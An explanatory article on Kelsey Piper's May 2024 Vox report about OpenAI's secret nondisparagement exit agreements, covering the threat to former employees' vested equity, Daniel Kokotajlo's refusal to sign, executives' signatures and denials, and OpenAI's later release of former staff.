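# Kelsey Piper's May 2024 Vox report on OpenAI's secret nondisparagement exit agreements

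## What Vox reported on 17 May 2024 and what led up to it

Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) is a news report about the exit agreement that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent to departing employees. The American news site Vox published it on 17 May 2024. Piper, a senior writer at Vox, reported that people who signed the agreement promised never to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke these promises, could lose equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

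The report appeared three days after the two leaders of OpenAI's main long-term safety team resigned, when outsiders were asking why people who left the company said so little about it. Piper attributed their silence to the exit agreement. How well the agreement explains it depends partly on the money involved, and OpenAI paid its employees in an unusual way.

### How OpenAI paid its staff

Like most technology companies, OpenAI paid its staff a salary plus equity. Start-ups usually give shares or options to buy shares, but OpenAI gave Profit Participation Units, or PPUs. Sherwood News attributes the difference to OpenAI's structure, in which investors put money into a for-profit subsidiary in return for a share of the profits, rather than owning part of OpenAI itself, and staff equity worked in a similar way. A PPU is therefore a claim on profits that may never come. Piper wrote on X after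 her article came out that this equity was still the larger part of many employees' pay.

Employee equity vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in portions over months of service. Many companies start with a one-year "cliff", a wait before the first quarter of the package vests. OpenAI later dropped its cliff, as Walker reported in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025). Someone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part, as is standard. Vested equity is pay for work already done, and employees normally expect to keep it.

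OpenAI was private, so people who kept their PPUs could not sell them on a stock market. They could sell only in a tender offer, a sale arranged by the company in which investors buy units from employees, as Victor and Woo explain in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. By June 2024 OpenAI had held three, according to CNBC (2024): in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically had to wait months longer than current staff to sell. Later that June, CNBC (2024) put OpenAI's valuation at over $80 billion and noted that, with no stock-market listing in sight, tender offers were the only way for holders to turn any of their units into cash in the near future.

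A later round gives some idea of the sums. Fortune (2024) reported in December that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from roughly 400 current and former employees, an average of about $4 million each if it bought the full amount. OpenAI's valuation had doubled over the preceding year, so the same holdings would have fetched less in May, but Piper's "millions" looks reasonable for people who had been there a while. PPUs still exist. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide, covers them alongside newer grants of restricted stock units.

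### Two kinds of promise

The exit agreement contained two promises with quite different effects, but Piper and many others who discussed it called the whole agreement an "NDA", short for nondisclosure agreement.

McGraw Hill's *Four Things You Should Know about Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2023) defines a nondisclosure clause, or confidentiality clause, in the usual way, as a legally enforceable agreement that certain information will stay confidential. A nondisparagement clause also restricts opinions, because the person who signs it promises not to speak badly of the other party. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, many courts have held that a true statement can still be disparaging. The firm cites a Georgia case where former employees lost after passing on accurate information about their old employer.

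An engineer who has signed only a nondisclosure clause may not describe an unreleased model, but she may call the company's published research poor. A nondisparagement clause would bar that criticism too. Piper gave much the same example on X, writing that a former employee who told a friend that OpenAI's latest public paper was low-quality could potentially be in breach.

OpenAI's exit agreement had a nondisparagement clause and a confidentiality clause that covered the agreement itself. Former employees who kept quiet because of the agreement therefore could not say so.

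### The week of 13 May

On Monday 13 May OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that the model responds to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. Piper's headline plays on the launch.

On Tuesday OpenAI (2024) announced that Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would succeed him. In a friendly farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans). Within hours Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, posted only "I resigned." Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, took the two departures as a sign that the safety side of the company might be hollowing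 out.

People read a great deal into those two words because of events six months earlier. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever apologised for his part and then rarely appeared in public, and "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke among people who suspected a secret and alarming breakthrough.

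Leike explained his resignation on Friday morning in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted the phrase "shiny products" in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The day-by-day log *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* reproduces passages in which he added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He did not mention an exit agreement.

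Computing power was a source of tension. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July. Several people told Fortune (2024) the week after the resignations that the team never got anything close to that. One said managers had never made clear whether the pledge meant an equal share each year or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker estimate that the team received around 1–2%.

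By Friday the team no longer existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was folding the team's work into its other research groups, a change that had begun "weeks ago". On that account, the reorganisation began before either leader resigned. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's role. The final version of Piper's article still said OpenAI had yet to name anyone to the role.

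Vox ran a second article that Friday, on why the safety staff were leaving. Sigal Samuel, in *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, counted at least five departures among the most safety-conscious employees since November, besides Sutskever and Leike. The Decoder's summary of her report names five: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Cullen O'Keefe, who resigned, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed, allegedly for leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo had first reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later disputed the allegation, saying that OpenAI had told him he was fired for raising security concerns with the board and denying that a document he had shared was sensitive, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security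 concerns to board*. Not all seven left in protest, but safety staff kept leaving. That August Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

Samuel's sources said the explanation was that safety-minded employees had stopped trusting Altman, rather than a secret breakthrough. One of them, speaking anonymously, described trust collapsing "like dominoes falling one by one". Samuel wrote that few people would say such things under their own names partly because of the exit agreements, and that anyone who refused to sign would give up their equity. Vox thus made the same claim twice in a day, but Samuel and Piper were colleagues working on the same story, so the second article should not count as independent confirmation of the first.

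On Saturday morning Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a joint reply to Leike about safety. Altman addressed the equity question in a separate post that afternoon, and Vox updated Piper's article for the last time at 7:30 pm Eastern time.

### What Piper had seen and what she inferred

Piper's best-supported claims were about the agreement itself. "I have seen the extremely restrictive off-boarding agreement," she wrote, and she described its nondisclosure and nondisparagement provisions, their lifelong term, and the rule that merely acknowledging the agreement would breach it. She quoted none of the wording, so on 17 May readers had to trust her summary. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed. The lifelong term may be the most ordinary part, though it sounds the most drastic. Drafters frequently leave nondisparagement clauses without an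 end date, according to *nondisparagement clause*, a glossary entry from the insurance publisher IRMI.

The article gave less evidence for the threat to vested equity. Piper wrote that a departing employee who declined to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, "can lose all vested equity", but she did not say which document gave OpenAI that power. She later traced it, in posts on X, to the papers that employees signed when they joined. The only named witness was Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign. Piper wrote that he "had to surrender" what would probably have become a huge sum. This is a stronger claim than "can lose" because it implies that the loss had already happened, which OpenAI soon disputed. The article also gave no figures to support "millions of dollars", and no comparison with other companies to support its statement that putting vested equity at risk is unusual.

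Piper wrote that no one who had worked at OpenAI was talking, and that the agreement was "a very clear reason for that". This explanation is an inference. A contract like this one would certainly give signatories a motive to keep quiet, but she did not report how many people had signed, or whether Sutskever or Leike had. Leike had criticised the company in public that same morning, and The Decoder could not establish whether the clauses applied to him. Former employees also had other reasons for discretion. Kokotajlo, who never signed the exit agreement, still could not say everything he knew, because he had accepted confidentiality terms when OpenAI hired him. But he was free of the nondisparagement clause, and he criticised OpenAI to Vox under his own name. One would expect this if the clause explained much of the silence, although it is a single case.

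In the rest of the article, Piper challenged OpenAI's stated openness. OpenAI had long said that it wanted AGI to benefit everyone and that it would accept outside oversight. Piper quoted Brockman, who told her in 2019 that the company wanted "broad input" on how to govern the technology, and Altman, who said in 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him. Outsiders can only oversee what they know about, and former employees know more than anyone else outside the company, so making them promise silence cuts off the overseers' best source. Piper concluded that OpenAI's concern for oversight and transparency "couldn't have run all that deep".

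This argument holds even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, because a former employee who fears losing the money will keep quiet anyway. Piper's further claim about the leadership's motives, that they "probably never intended" the world to have much input, is less well supported. She may be right, but harsh terms can also get into a contract through aggressive lawyers and inattentive executives, and the article contains no evidence about who wanted the terms or who had read them.

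Vox altered the article several times in the day after it appeared. In the version Piper sent to newsletter subscribers on 17 May, the passage on equity ends with a note that OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment. By Saturday evening, Piper had added OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if they refused to sign. She had also added that sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy, and that Altman now acknowledged a provision about "potential equity cancellation" in the exit documents. Her central claims did not change. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) copied the two key paragraphs onto his blog on the day of publication, and they match the Saturday version word for word.

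## How the exit terms tied earned pay to silence, and why Daniel Kokotajlo refused

After her article appeared, Piper kept hearing from people who said that agreements like this were normal and from others who asked how they could be legal. She answered both in a thread on X that explained how OpenAI could threaten pay its staff had already earned. The explanation involves two documents that an employee might sign years apart.

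### From the joining papers to the exit agreement

New employees at OpenAI signed paperwork that set out the terms of their PPUs. One clause, headed "Release of Claims", gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release, which is a waiver of legal claims, covering everything up to the day they left. If they missed the deadline, "such Grantee's Units shall be cancelled and reduced to zero", effective from that day. If an employee died, even their estate had to sign. Piper pointed out that the cancellation applied to vested units, because a separate clause already returned unvested units to OpenAI whenever someone left.

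Piper wrote that nobody she had spoken to at OpenAI gave this line much thought, and it does look harmless. An employee who signs a general release can no longer sue over, say, a bonus she thinks the company owes her, but most people who leave on decent terms have no such claim and lose nothing by signing. The clause also concerns only disputes that already exist on the leaving date. Nothing in the wording suggests a lifelong promise never to criticise the company, so even someone who read the contract closely could have expected only a waiver.

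OpenAI sent departing employees a much longer document to sign as their "general release". It contained the nondisparagement clause and a confidentiality clause that covered the document itself. An arbitration clause moved disputes from the courts to a private arbitrator, and a nonsolicitation clause limited attempts to recruit OpenAI's staff. A "noninterference" clause barred signatories from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with parties including investors, suppliers and "current or prospective employees". The reach of that clause is unclear, but on a broad reading, a former employee might breach it by privately advising a friend to turn down a job at OpenAI.

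One reader of the thread suggested that, because the joining papers required only a general release, a departing employee could have her own lawyer draft a plain one and deliver it within the 60 days. This might have worked, but she would have had to notice that the exit agreement went beyond what the joining papers required, pay a lawyer, and risk losing her equity if OpenAI rejected the substitute.

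Secrecy helped keep the arrangement going. Employees learned what "general release" meant in practice only when they left, and once they had signed, they could not warn their colleagues or anyone weighing a job offer. Piper found vague rumours inside the company, but many people still did not know the details. A person close to OpenAI told her they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign.

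Former employees still faced pressure after signing. Piper wrote that OpenAI could exclude them from its tender offers at its discretion, and that they constantly worried it would. Over the years, this may have done more to keep people quiet than the 60-day deadline, because it lasted as long as they held units and OpenAI would not have had to prove that anyone had broken a promise.

The critics' strongest argument is that OpenAI was buying lifelong silence with money it already owed. In an ordinary severance deal, the company offers something extra in return for a nondisparagement promise, and an employee who declines keeps everything she has earned. An OpenAI employee who declined could lose what was often most of her pay for all her years there, and she learned this only as she was leaving, with a deadline to decide.

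This case assumes that OpenAI would have treated a refusal to sign the long document as a failure to deliver a general release. Kokotajlo believed it would, and the internal documents that Vox published on 22 May have some bearing on the question.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo trained in philosophy and joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, studying how companies and governments should handle very powerful AI. He quit in April 2024 and wrote publicly that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready."

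Kokotajlo's later accounts suggest that no single event made him lose faith in OpenAI. He told Samuel that he had joined with substantial hope that the company would become more responsible as it got closer to AGI, and that he gradually stopped trusting its leaders to do so. He told Goldman (2024), in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had begun to consider leaving before the board fired Altman, and that the removal of three safety-focused board members after Altman's return "sort of sealed the deal". He did not regret joining but wished he had left sooner.

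Kokotajlo first described his refusal in detail in a few comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. A user called simeon_c had suggested that people who fund AI safety work might repay some of what Kokotajlo had lost by not signing. Kokotajlo's replies came before the Vox report, since Piper mentions in it that he had confirmed the loss publicly, so his account does not depend on hers. Simeon_c later thought it likely that Piper had taken early hints from the discussion, though he was guessing and asked her to confirm or deny it.

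Even after refusing to sign, Kokotajlo was "still not completely free to speak", as he put it, because the confidentiality terms from his hiring still applied. He could call the company reckless, but he could not support the charge with confidential information, such as details of an unreleased model.

Kokotajlo found the equity hard to value but guessed that it would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant the family had about $15 in other assets for every $85 of equity it had given up.

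Dollar figures for the equity were reported later. A June 2024 NZ Herald story gives Kokotajlo's own estimate of roughly $1.7 million. If that was 85% of his family's wealth, they would have had about $2 million with the equity and $300,000 without it. TIME puts the equity at about $2 million. The introduction to a 2025 podcast interview with him, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, describes him as "risking millions", which seems slightly exaggerated.

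Kokotajlo first explained in forum comments that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future, was not yet sure what he would want to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". In a thread on X that June, he was firmer. He said that he and his wife had thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak up mattered more than the equity, and that he had told OpenAI he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. The two accounts are broadly consistent, but the forum comments are probably the better guide to his state of mind, because he wrote them before he became well known for refusing. Someone in the forum discussion also pointed out that, if he had signed, the nondisparagement clause would have stopped him from giving his reason for leaving.

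### Was it worth it?

Kokotajlo himself did not know whether his freedom to speak would do more good than the money could. One LessWrong user raised the hardest case, in which he would have donated the money to good causes.

Another user thought that it clearly would. He argued that anyone who has signed a secret or very broad agreement with a leading AI company should probably not hold a leadership position in AI safety, and especially not a policy job, because nobody can tell what that person is leaving unsaid. Kokotajlo had a decent chance of doing that kind of work, which few people could do. A third user objected that nondisclosure agreements are routine. He had signed at least three with OpenAI, one of them just to give a talk at its office. But he agreed that a secret nondisparagement agreement should disqualify people from roles in which others might take their silence about a company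 as a good sign.

This seems sound as a rule about whom to trust, but it explains less well what Kokotajlo stood to lose by signing. The agreement was secret, so employers could not have held it against him. Critics later complained that other signatories had moved into policy and leadership jobs without telling anyone what they had signed.

When Kokotajlo refused, he was giving up most of his family's wealth for the right to say things he had not yet worked out. Most of the benefit came from publicity, which he had not counted on and rather feared. The 85% figure spread widely on X, and he became one of the best-known critics of the AI companies. He helped to organise a public letter asking them to protect employees who warn about risks, and he now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In hindsight, the refusal seems to have been a good choice on altruistic grounds, because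 $1.7 million in donations would probably not have drawn as much attention.

Some readers wanted a remedy that didn't depend on each former employee's choice. Repaying people who refuse to sign the agreement would make refusing easier, but one user preferred to fund a lawsuit against OpenAI. A win would help every former employee, including those who never heard about the repayment fund, and the company would not keep the equity.

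### How much of the silence the agreement explains

Some of the best evidence for Piper's explanation predates her article. William Saunders, who had managed a team of four at OpenAI studying how language models work internally, resigned on 15 February 2024. That May, posting on LessWrong as William_S, he described his work in a few dry sentences and gave his resignation date. When a reader asked what had prompted him to post this now, he replied "No comment." People often retell this, slightly inaccurately, as his answer to why he resigned. Someone did ask him that on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he published the same text, and he gave no reason there either.

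It is odd to announce one's resignation, unprompted and almost three months late, and then refuse to say why, though a private person might have answered the same way. One LessWrong reader had noticed that former OpenAI staff kept going quiet when asked whether they had signed an agreement they could not mention. He concluded that such an agreement must exist and was presumably tied to their PPUs. Piper's report soon confirmed both points. However, his prediction concerned silence about the agreement itself, which the confidentiality clause explains almost by definition, rather than silence about OpenAI's conduct.

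Second-hand testimony suggests that the terms kept some former employees quiet. Soumith Chintala, an AI engineer at Meta, wrote on the day of the report that several former OpenAI employees had confirmed the terms to him and told him this was why they said nothing negative about their time there. Geoffrey Irving's case is consistent with that. He was one of the few former OpenAI researchers who had already criticised its leadership in public, and Piper later mentioned that OpenAI had never offered him such an agreement.

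It is harder to tell how the exit agreement affected Leike. He criticised OpenAI on the morning of 17 May, before the report appeared, so fear of the agreement did not silence him. But he wrote that his last day had been 16 May. If the usual terms applied to him, he had until mid-July to sign, and he may have spoken before deciding whether to do so. His criticism was also restrained. He did not name Altman, and he ended by telling OpenAI's staff, as Fortune reported, that he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

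Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, said that he had no nondisparagement obligation to the company, so such a clause does not explain how much or little he said about it. Sutskever, whose silence had caused the most speculation, did have a nondisparagement agreement, but Piper later wrote that it was mutual, meaning OpenAI had also promised not to disparage him. A departing co-founder may well have wanted that. His silence is therefore weak evidence of how the threat to vested equity affected ordinary employees.

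People had other reasons to keep quiet besides their original confidentiality terms. Many had friends at the company, and those with unsold units had a stake in its reputation whatever they had signed. When someone on X suggested that fear of Altman might hold people back more than the money, Piper replied that many of those she had interviewed felt that fear. Caution could also start before anyone resigned. Kokotajlo told Goldman of a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He was himself hesitant to speak, even after giving up so much to be free to do so.

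Some people may also have had little to reveal. One reader guessed that they left because of many subtle problems rather than one dramatic secret. If so, the nondisparagement clause would have mattered more than outsiders assumed. Someone can leak a dramatic secret anonymously, but the clause forbade named insiders from saying that the leadership had become careless, a judgment that is persuasive mainly when it comes from them.

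OpenAI began releasing former employees from the clause in late May. According to Piper, the overwhelming majority made no immediate public comment, not even to say that they had been released. A former employee who had been under one of the agreements said that some people still worried the company could retaliate in other ways, some were taking their time, and most did not want to criticise a former employer or get mixed up in a controversy. He thought some might never have noticed the clause when they signed. The muted response is imperfect evidence against the idea that many critics were waiting for permission to speak. Former employees still needed OpenAI's tender offers to sell their units, so the release removed only part of the pressure to stay quiet.

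More former employees did speak up later. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left, said that AI labs were taking a "very risky gamble" with humanity (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). That spring, according to Fortune, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and several of them, including Adler and Kokotajlo, also signed an open letter against OpenAI's plans to restructure. Some of this would probably have put their equity at risk under the old terms. But the restructuring had also given them something new to object to, and twelve people is a small share of those who had left.

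## OpenAI's answer and the evidence on what its leaders knew

OpenAI did not deny asking departing staff to sign the exit agreement, but it disputed the threat to their equity. A spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, the company replied, "This statement reflects reality."

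That did not answer her question. If OpenAI had been telling people until that day that it might cancel their equity, it was changing its policy, even if it had never cancelled anyone's.

On Saturday 18 May, Altman acknowledged the cancellation provision on X but repeated that OpenAI had never used it. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said the team had been fixing the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

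Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. On Wednesday 22 May, Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, answered questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, Vox published internal OpenAI documents that made parts of the leaders' account hard to accept.

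### Was the threat real?

The documents included emails in which OpenAI's representatives pressed people to sign quickly. One departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that "we're just doing things by the book". Their original contracts gave them 60 days. OpenAI seems to have extended the deadline for those who persisted, but Vox found that most gave in.

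These emails also bear on whether OpenAI would have accepted a plain waiver of claims as the "general release" that the joining papers required. Its representatives told people that their equity depended on signing the long exit agreement. The company might have backed down in court, but an employee with a week to decide had little reason to count on that.

One former employee declined to sign the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new documents with a different threat. If he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", which were the only practical way to sell his units. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describes an agreement with the same wording. The paperwork also required anyone who wanted to sell to comply with company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

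With this second threat, OpenAI could let someone keep their equity but make it nearly worthless to them for years. Altman's statement that the company had never clawed anything back could therefore be literally true. Piper was also right that people could lose their equity, because the contracts allowed it and OpenAI's staff had warned people in writing.

In May, an OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price in tender offers "regardless of where they work". In June, the company told CNBC that this also held regardless of "what they signed at departure". The June statement comes closer to denying that OpenAI had ever excluded anyone from a sale for refusing to sign. But it covered only "eligible" employees, and the letter had threatened to make people ineligible. Even at the same price, former employees could sell less in at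 least two tender offers, with a limit of $2 million of equity compared with $10 million for current employees.

OpenAI's record of never cancelling equity is limited evidence that it wouldn't have done so, because almost everyone signed and the company had few occasions to act on the threat. Nobody outside the company can say whether OpenAI would have carried out the threat, but it could keep people quiet either way.

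Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity, although Piper had written that he "had to surrender" it and he had himself said he gave it up. He quit in April, so his 60 days would have run out between 31 May and 29 June, and the clause could not yet have cancelled his equity when Vox published on 17 May. Within a week, OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested units whether or not their owner had signed.

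Piper's wording was therefore too strong. Kokotajlo accepted the loss of his equity when he refused to sign, and he had good reason to expect it, but the loss never became final. His decision was still a sacrifice, because he made it before OpenAI had promised anything. No one can know what OpenAI would have done without the publicity. It might have quietly let the deadline pass, or it might have cancelled his units and relied on his reluctance to go to court.

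### What the signatures prove

Several executives had signed the documents that Vox published. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's vice president of people, signed a separation letter stating that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units. Lightcap signed the exit agreement, which listed keeping vested equity as the employee's reward for signing.

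Altman signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handles staff equity. Piper recalled scrolling to the signature page to find out who had set up the arrangement and seeing three signatures, all of them Altman's.

Besides the 60-day clause, the papers let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and choose who took part in tender offers. CNBC found that a document related to Aestas, a company OpenAI had set up to manage these offers, also let OpenAI buy out a former employee at any time for the "fair market value" of their units. This alarmed people because they had to send the US tax authorities a form putting that value at $0 each time they received units. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at that price.

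Altman's signature proves that he formally approved the papers and had the chance to read them, but not that he read them or remembered one clause a year later. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare for them. The clause also mentioned only a general release, so reading it would not have told him about the promises of silence.

However, Altman's denial seems to have covered the threat to equity as well as the promises of silence. He wrote "i did not know this was happening" just after discussing the provision on equity cancellation, so most readers would take him to mean that he had not known about it. The papers he signed contained that threat. He may have failed to notice it, but then his apology should have mentioned that he had signed them.

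Kwon's position is more awkward, because a line in a letter to a departing employee is much harder to overlook than a clause in incorporation papers. But he also claimed less. He told staff that the team had "caught" the provision, which could mean that people had known about the wording for years and only recently seen it as a problem.

The timing also counts against the leaders. OpenAI also said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating the documents in April. Yet Lightcap's signature is on an exit agreement of 29 April 2024 that still had the old terms. Rewriting a contract can take weeks, but OpenAI could have taken an afternoon to tell its staff to stop warning departing employees about their equity.

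People who followed the story disagreed about whether Altman's claim of ignorance was plausible. Some defended him by arguing that he was too shrewd to have approved terms that were bound to leak and cause an outcry. But the provision had been in place for about five years without one, and it might have stayed secret for longer if Kokotajlo had signed. Critics replied that lawyers don't normally add a power over earned pay to a contract without asking the client, which seems a fairly strong point. They also thought Altman could hardly have believed that former staff were all promising, in return for nothing, never to criticise OpenAI. That argument works only if he knew they were making such promises, which is part of what he denied.

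Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied with an apology for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us" and did not address the question. Piper wrote that the signatures "complicate" the leaders' claims and that it was hard to understand how executives could have signed such documents without realising what was happening. Gizmodo went further and reported that the documents "suggest Altman did know".

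Piper's version fits the evidence better. Given Kwon's letter and Lightcap's agreement, it is hard to believe that nobody senior knew OpenAI was threatening people's equity. It is more plausible that Altman signed the holding company's papers without taking in that clause. If so, he was careless about a matter worth millions of dollars to his staff, but he did not necessarily lie.

Some employees judged the leadership more harshly. CNBC reported that one who resigned in early June wrote on the company's internal Slack that his trust in the leaders had been "completely broken" after he heard their responses. He asked how Altman expected people to trust him with AGI when Altman had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing staff.

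Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, made the accusation in court in April 2025. He was one of the twelve former employees who asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit. In a three-page declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the agreements and his part in them, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Markov also said, according to Futurism, that Altman told an all-hands meeting he had not known the clause existed, and that Vox published the documents with Altman's signature immediately afterwards. That matches Bloomberg's report of a staff meeting on 22 May.

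Markov's declaration is useful evidence that Altman repeated his denial to staff in person, but it adds little on whether the denial was false. Markov seems to have concluded that it was false from the same signatures everyone else had seen. The Decoder quotes him as writing that "this course of events" led him to that conclusion. He also concluded that Altman was probably lying about other important things, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, which goes well beyond what the exit agreements could show.

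Markov worked for a competitor, which might seem to give him a motive for attacking OpenAI, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had said about Altman. In its statement, the company defended the planned restructuring and said, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere".

### Who was released

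Altman's offer of 18 May required worried former employees to come to him, which would be hard for anyone afraid of losing their savings. By 22 May OpenAI had decided to contact them instead. It told Vox that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and releasing former employees from the promises they had made, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

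Former employees received the message on Thursday 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told them that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. The company also said it would not enforce the nonsolicitation clause. It acknowledged only that former employees "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep their equity, although Kwon's separation letter had told them this.

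Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees, and some readers wondered who was left out. Because anyone still under the old terms could not say so, OpenAI could in principle have released most people, received favorable coverage, and kept a few well-informed critics bound.

Piper thought this unlikely. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the release later told her that OpenAI had freed them, and she saw nothing they had in common that would have let the company single them out. Many others later confirmed that they had been freed too. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the message, except people with mutual agreements. Those who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get it, but OpenAI released them if they emailed its human resources department. She also thought that anyone left out would probably have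 contacted her anonymously, and that releasing people selectively would be hard to hide and would benefit OpenAI little.

This is good evidence that the release was broad, though it comes from people willing to talk to a journalist and is weaker for the most prominent former employees. Besides Sutskever, Piper thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI, probably had mutual agreements. The exception for mutual agreements is understandable, since OpenAI would otherwise have freed the other side while remaining bound itself. But some of the people best placed to judge OpenAI may still be unable to criticise it, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are silent by choice.

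### The tender offers

Piper called the release "a huge step forward" from Altman's first apology, but she wanted OpenAI to promise not to stop anyone from selling their equity because they had criticised it or refused to sign. In late May, a former employee asked the company whether it would exclude people from tender offers "under any circumstances". He had not received a reply when CNBC reported on the matter on 11 June.

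Later that month, OpenAI changed its stock sale rules so that former employees would have the same sales limit as current staff, and those who had joined competitors could take part in the official tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It had previously made people at competitors sell separately, on the grounds that sellers in an official tender received confidential financial information. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the clause that let it buy people out at "fair market value". Current staff would still have priority if people wanted to sell more stock than investors would buy.

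That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI to give up any other provisions it could use to punish people who raised concerns, for example by excluding them from tender offers. OpenAI replied, as it had many times before, that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, but it did not answer the question about tender offers.

Former employees seem to have been able to sell since then. Fortune reported that each participant in the December 2024 round could sell up to $10 million of stock, and that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he owned. In August 2025, current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion more at a $500 billion valuation (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). That was nearly six times OpenAI's valuation in February 2024, so former employees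 who still held units had even more to lose if the company ever shut them out.

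## Whether the terms were unusual or enforceable, and what still keeps AI staff quiet

Some people told Piper that OpenAI's terms were normal, which was true of parts of them. She replied on X that the other leading AI labs had no similar policies. When people asked how the terms could be legal, she said the terms might not hold up in court.

### How unusual the terms were

Nearly every technology company makes new employees promise not to disclose its confidential information. Many also offer dismissed employees severance pay in return for a promise not to disparage the company.

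OpenAI made at least one offer of this kind. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company fired him just before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest, and offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers. He refused. OpenAI was at least offering him something new, since he had not yet earned the equity, though the timing looks harsh.

Other people had to sign to keep equity that had already vested. Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to take back vested equity, a remark Business Insider repeated.

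Companies had occasionally taken back vested equity for other reasons. In 2011 Yee Lee, a former manager at Skype, discovered that his contract let the company buy back his vested options for no more than they had cost him, so he made nothing from Skype's sale to Microsoft. That also caused an outcry, but Skype was not asking him to keep quiet.

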